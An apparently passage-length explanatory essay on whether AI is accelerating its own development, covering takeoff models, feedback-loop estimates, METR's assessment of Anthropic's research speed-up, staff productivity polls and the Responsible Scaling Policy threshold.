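Much of the progress in these results comes from the initial jump in speed. With the median values (*r* = 1.2 and an exponent of 0.3 in place of λ), each doubling at first takes about 97 per cent as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates a little, then slows down once efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten. An eightfold jump that lasted for a year without any further acceleration would be enough for three years of overall progress, so the simulation doesn't need strong carry-over to produce a fast take-off.

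The simulation starts after AI has taken over every kind of AI research. If each specialism takes separate effort to automate, as premise 3 implies, most of the delay comes before the simulation begins. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. Other assumptions tend to make them underestimate the speed of progress, especially the assumption that a company adds no chips during the take-off. Their main conclusions still hold in a version that includes retraining and in another where automation arrives gradually.

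### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues study the period before full automation and ask whether AI already improves AI research enough to keep progress accelerating, even with no growth in staff or computing power. Their feedback loop has three links, in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of the three links, and it has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

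They estimate two of the links from published data. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so doubling research effort seems to roughly double efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on this calculation Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

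The link from capability to research effort is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little less than half, and the loop has about 56 per cent of the strength it needs.

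Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains are only 2 to 4 per cent a point, so the loop would have to become roughly three and a half to seven times stronger to reach the 15 per cent threshold. The threshold may also be higher than that. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, each doubling of effort brings less than one doubling of efficiency. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

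The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam was more sceptical, estimating in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI progress to remain extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point. But he thinks returns will keep diminishing, so self-improvement won't lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

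His range overlaps with the one we get by putting METR's survey results into Cunningham and colleagues' formula. So the gap between "almost strong enough" and "far too weak" may come largely from different estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers, which both surveys measured by asking them.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on the same blog as Naam's essay, summarises a related argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because *r* can still be above 1.

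People who expect faster progress can accept Naam's figure for today and still expect the loop to pass the threshold soon. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop has been getting stronger. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when neither model was much use to researchers. METR attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, although its analysis relies on data that outsiders can't check. Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need a great deal of recorded expert work in most fields, but he thinks AI research is more like mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later OpenAI reported that a model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel expects a similar leap in AI research, where persistence could also uncover many easy improvements.

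Mathematics may be a misleading guide, however. A computer can check a formal proof at once, without experiments or human judgement. Some AI research is similarly easy to check, such as making code run faster, but deciding which question to pursue is not. If only part of the work resembles mathematics, the self-improvement loop might accelerate for a while and then stall.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient makes training as a whole slightly less than twice as efficient. Progress looks explosive at first, then stops until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Progress can also stop because an algorithm reaches a limit on its efficiency. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can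 never become more than twice as fast on that chip. If there are many problems and none is decisive, as Premise 2 holds, we should expect spurts of this kind.

### What AI can do and how cheaply it does it

In Tadepalli's model, capability and efficiency must both improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating instead of stalling. He divides AI research into many tasks, all necessary to some extent, and measures capability by the share of them that AI can do. If that share grows too slowly, the tasks that still require people limit the pace of progress, however efficient AI becomes at the rest.

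Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates the growing share from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that longer tasks are harder and that AI can do every task up to a certain length. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Because the chips in his model are fixed, he counts only the 46 per cent of growth in the time horizon that another study attributes to better software.

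Each condition has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks that AI can do and 1.07 for efficiency, which is the figure in the table of estimates. When he varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. In another 37 per cent, AI learned new tasks fast enough but didn't become efficient fast enough. He warns that the data are too noisy to treat 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

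This seems to contradict the common view that the last few tasks requiring people will hold up a take-off. But the result depends on equating a task's difficulty with its length. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed because of poor research decisions, not poor engineering, and judgement may not automatically improve as models learn to complete longer programming tasks. Tadepalli also leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training. His estimate is therefore better evidence about whether AI labour could replace human labour than about whether the replacement would cause a take-off.

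His finding about efficiency is more useful because companies could check it. The annual rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than all the other inputs combined. The conditions never held together in the fifth of cases with the slowest gains, but they did in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by reporting each year how much computation their models need to do the same work.

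### Timing one milestone at a time

Davidson and Houlden explain that the forecast behind *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, relies less on estimates of *r*. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI, and then allow for how much AI would speed up the work by that stage.

Two of their milestones are a superhuman coder, which matches the best people at programming but has worse research taste, and a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best people at the whole job. Both would exist in many copies and work much faster than people. According to Davidson and Houlden, the *AI 2027* analysis implies that the coder would make software progress 5 times as fast and the researcher 417 times as fast.

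To illustrate the method with invented durations, suppose people alone would need four years to get from the coder to the researcher, and another hundred years to reach a system far beyond it. Dividing the first period by 5 gives a little less than ten months. Dividing the second by 417 gives less than three months, so the step that would take people longer is now the faster one. Together, the 104 years of human research take about a year.

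Dividing the whole period by the speed-up assumes that AI can shorten every part of it. At a factor of 5, this is fairly safe, because up to a fifth of the original time could be waiting that AI can't reduce. At a factor of 417, a year of today's research could include less than one day of such waiting. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for limited compute in their speed-up estimates by considering how better researchers could run smaller experiments and waste fewer of them. But if the last step needed even two three-month training runs, one after the other, it would take nearly nine months instead of three, because the runs would take six months however fast the researchers were.

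Waiting for specialists can slow a take-off in the same way. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out that building a model takes data scientists, programmers, systems engineers, people who find or create training data, and safety teams. Some of this work is hard to automate even when AI writes all the code. For instance, somebody may have to negotiate for access to a collection of undigitised scientific papers. A system could pass the superhuman coder milestone while several of these jobs still moved at human speed, and the speed-up would then depend on the slowest of them.

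Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 20 per cent chance of a take-off faster than the median case in *AI 2027*. That makes the *AI 2027* forecast aggressive but not absurd, and the two methods share few assumptions.

Naam argues that the forecast already overestimates current AI. The *AI 2027* scenario implied that by July 2026 the best models would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person about 11 hours. He reads OpenAI's internal data as showing that level of success only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. He accepts that the two figures cover different kinds of task. A company's real research problems are often messier than test questions, so the 44-fold gap probably exaggerates how far AI has fallen behind the forecast.

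According to Naam, the follow-up project *AI 2040* still described *AI 2027* in 2026 as roughly the future its team expected, and said that events were following it more closely than even its team had predicted. Naam and *AI 2040* could both be right about the evidence they emphasise, because models have improved quickly on tests with clear answers and more slowly at the daily work of an AI company. A milestone forecast depends on the daily work, because that is what the speed-up is supposed to multiply.

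## What measurements inside AI companies show

Forecasts of a take-off depend on how much AI speeds up the work of the companies that build it. If each improvement makes the next one easier, a company's models should start to improve faster even when its computing power grows no faster than before. But if each step has to wait for specialists, for earlier results or for a finding to spread, AI should make individual tasks much faster but speed up overall progress far less.

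A company could find that its staff finish tasks many times faster while its models improve somewhat faster. The size of that gap would then matter, as would whether the overall pace of improvement keeps rising or settles at a higher level.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, employee surveys, and figures on the company's spending on running AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment,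 though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

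METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But training compute may still have kept growing at its usual pace, so this isn't a test of self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips, which is what *r* describes. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of today's acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025.

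That guess implies that AI made Anthropic's progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The pace rose by 0.9 times its old value, and 80 per cent of that increase is about 0.7. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times.

METR had reasons to expect less. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, it explains, so a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who compared the slow and fast imaginary companies, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

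The result counts against premise 1, that solving one intelligence-amplification problem helps little with the next. If a better model added little to the research behind its successor, AI could not have caused most of a near-doubling. But a loop too weak to sustain itself could also have this effect by amplifying human discoveries. A *k* of slightly less than 0.4 would make progress 1.6 times as fast, since 1 / (1 − 0.375) = 1.6. To sustain itself, such a loop would have to become almost three times as strong, whereas Naam estimated 5 to 10 times. The true *k* would be higher if the newest models' contributions have yet to show up in their successors.

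### How firm the estimate is

The figure of 1.9 depends on which models METR included and what it compared them with.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's published estimate, without the newest of those models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

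The 1.7 figure comes from the technical document Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5. METR says its own figure is higher because it used data on newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was close to that trend. At the earlier rate of about 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. One large discovery could produce a jump of that size without making the next discovery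 any easier. The unreleased models suggest a faster rate of progress instead, but outsiders can't test them.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. Anthropic's early scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first reason would weaken the case for acceleration, because part of the 1.9 would then come from an unusually low starting rate.

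Like every measure of intelligence, the index also has a problem of scale. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, but a point gained in 2026 may be worth more or less to AI research than one gained in 2024. METR lists evidence that the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact, and reasons it may overstate them.

Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material, and they did depend on it. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

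Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern relates to premise 4, that results must spread before others can build on them. It implies that rivals could use the findings quickly if they had them, and that secrecy causes much of the delay between companies.

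Researchers outside the companies can check whether public discoveries are accelerating. In a note published by METR in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made them more frequent. Anyone can check such records, which is a great advantage over redacted data. For algorithms, however, the records leave out whatever AI companies keep secret, so a lab could be making rapid progress while the public record stays flat. A rising record could mean that each discovery helps with the next, but it could also mean that more people are searching or that they are spending more on computing.

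### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report a far larger effect than METR found. In informal polls on the company's internal messaging system, staff using its most capable unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain.

Infobae notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Several things could explain the gap between 12 and 1.9:

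- People may overestimate the help they get. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes a METR trial from 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. That is an overestimate by a factor of about 1.4. An error of the same size would turn a real gain of 8.4 into a reported 12.
- AI may speed up only part of the work. By Amdahl's law, if half of the original work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast.
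- Research needs compute as well as labour, and people duplicate each other's work. The formulas in Davidson and Houlden's simulation turn a factor of 12 into about 2.1 if it means extra workers, or 3.5 if it means faster thinking.
- Some of the extra work may not be worth much. An engineer who can get a chart or a small tool in minutes may ask for many that nobody would have spent a day on before.
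- The two figures cover different periods. The polls describe October 2026, while the 1.9 describes growth over a year in which staff mostly used weaker models.
- The research may have become harder, so that Anthropic needs much more work just to keep up its old pace.

Overestimation can't easily explain the whole gap unless the error is much larger than in the 2025 trial. The other explanations have different implications for a take-off. If the periods explain most of the gap, overall progress should soon speed up again as the newest models contribute to their successors. If waiting and shortages of compute explain it, staff could report that their productivity had doubled again with little effect on the pace of progress. Under the formula for extra workers, doubling labour again would speed up progress by only about 23 per cent.

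The amount of code that staff produce is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It added that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much a researcher's total output would rise if they produced eight times as much code. Assuming each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, he found that every standard economic model he tried gave a gain of more than 2x from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

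In a simple model, the gain in research output from writing more code depends on how important code is to the research. If output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. If it rises with the fifth root, the same increase multiplies output by about 1.5. These figures are much closer to METR's estimate than the staff polls are. They suggest that the gap between what AI does for a researcher and what it does for the company may be much narrower than 12 against 1.9.

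That matters for premise 5, which holds that many steps must happen in order. We would expect a large gap if researchers finished their own tasks quickly and then waited for experiments. But duplicated work, exaggeration and unimportant extra tasks would also produce one, and asking researchers how productive they feel can't separate these causes from waiting.

### Tasks with a score and research without one

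METR's main conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. A company can train its models directly on tasks that have a clear score. It can't directly train them to decide whether to abandon a promising idea, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment made that decision badly.

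Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Just Showed Us AI Building Itself* reports that, in one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview made a piece of AI training code run 52 times as fast. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it about 4 times as fast. The goal was clear, and the model could time each version and keep the fastest. This is strong evidence that some optimisation work no longer needs a human specialist, which counts against premise 3 for that kind of work. The result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast, because engineers have already spent years speeding up the code for its largest runs.

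Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude "leads", with people supervising. It put the share at under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Claude models made the ratings, so the figures depend partly on their judgement of their own work. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

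The extrapolation assumes that the rest of the work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter. Companies will presumably hand over the easiest work first, so the share could rise quickly and then stall on problems without clear scores. It could also rise quickly to 100% if research judgement turns out to be one general skill.

The 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads can't by itself explain a doubling of the pace. If Claude did that share instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from help with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish described METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions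 to model training on its own.

These findings bear on premise 6, that automated researchers inherit the limits of human research. Anthropic has not replaced its researchers with AI, so its doubled pace is weak evidence of how fast research would go without people. Human direction may be the main limit on the 1.9-fold speedup, in which case research would go much faster without it. Or people may be supplying judgement that the models lack, and research would go worse without them.

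OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

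Naam bases his estimate that models can reliably do only 15-minute research tasks on a chart OpenAI published of its models' performance on real tasks inside the company. He reads the results as roughly flat. His estimate is compatible with the claim that an AI intern can do several days' work, because the two are judged by different standards. An agent can finish a long, well-defined task with some human help and still fail too often on short, messy ones to work unsupervised.

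A flat line could also understate progress if staff give the models harder problems as the models improve. Even so, Naam's reading is the best evidence from inside a company that gains on tests carry over weakly to everyday research. By contrast, thezvi takes METR's result to mean that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, but that result concerns a different company and a different kind of work.

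### The bottlenecks that METR looked for

METR considered limits on better algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. thezvi notes that Anthropic then removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public version.

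The finding is most relevant to premise 1 and to the models in which a shortage of experiment compute limits progress. If compute were already a hard limit, it would be hard to explain how the pace doubled without faster growth in training compute. But a bottleneck can slow progress without stopping it, so the finding doesn't rule out long waits for experiments.

METR's list also has no separate entry for waiting or for the spread of findings, the subjects of premises 4 and 5. Anthropic finished training one of the unreleased models in July, the next in August or September and a third in September or October, so new models arrived every month or two. This is weak evidence about waiting, because overlapping runs could produce the same schedule even if each took three months or more. Only the start dates would show whether Anthropic has shortened the wait before a new idea reaches a finished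 model.

Useful evidence on premise 3 would show how progress is divided among employees, and METR had access to records that attributed progress to particular people. If a few experts account for most of the progress, AI that multiplies everyone else's output would speed up the company far less than the staff polls suggest. But a model with those experts' judgement could then be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones.

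### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning sign under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities in its models, so it matters to the company whether the figure is above or below 2. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, quotes the standard as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

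In August 2026, Anthropic stated in its public Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), however, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

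A difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for any of these methods to detect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after reading the November assessment that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

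The choice of baseline matters more than the rounding. METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when staff already had some help from AI, so a comparison with research before any AI assistance could give a higher figure. If only AI's contribution counts, however, METR's 80 per cent guess implies a lower figure of 1.6. People who accept the same data could therefore reasonably disagree about which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

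In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had similarly objected that the staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions, and that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. The November findings support the second objection, since Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while people were still directing most of the work.

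McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. On 5 November, he promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace, including where the company stood against its policy. The estimates published in autumn 2026 rose from at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 with Haiku 5.5 and then 1.9, but each used different data, so they can't show whether the pace is still rising. Scores for each new model on the same set of tests, with the dates its training began and ended, would show whether Anthropic's pace had doubled once or was still increasing.
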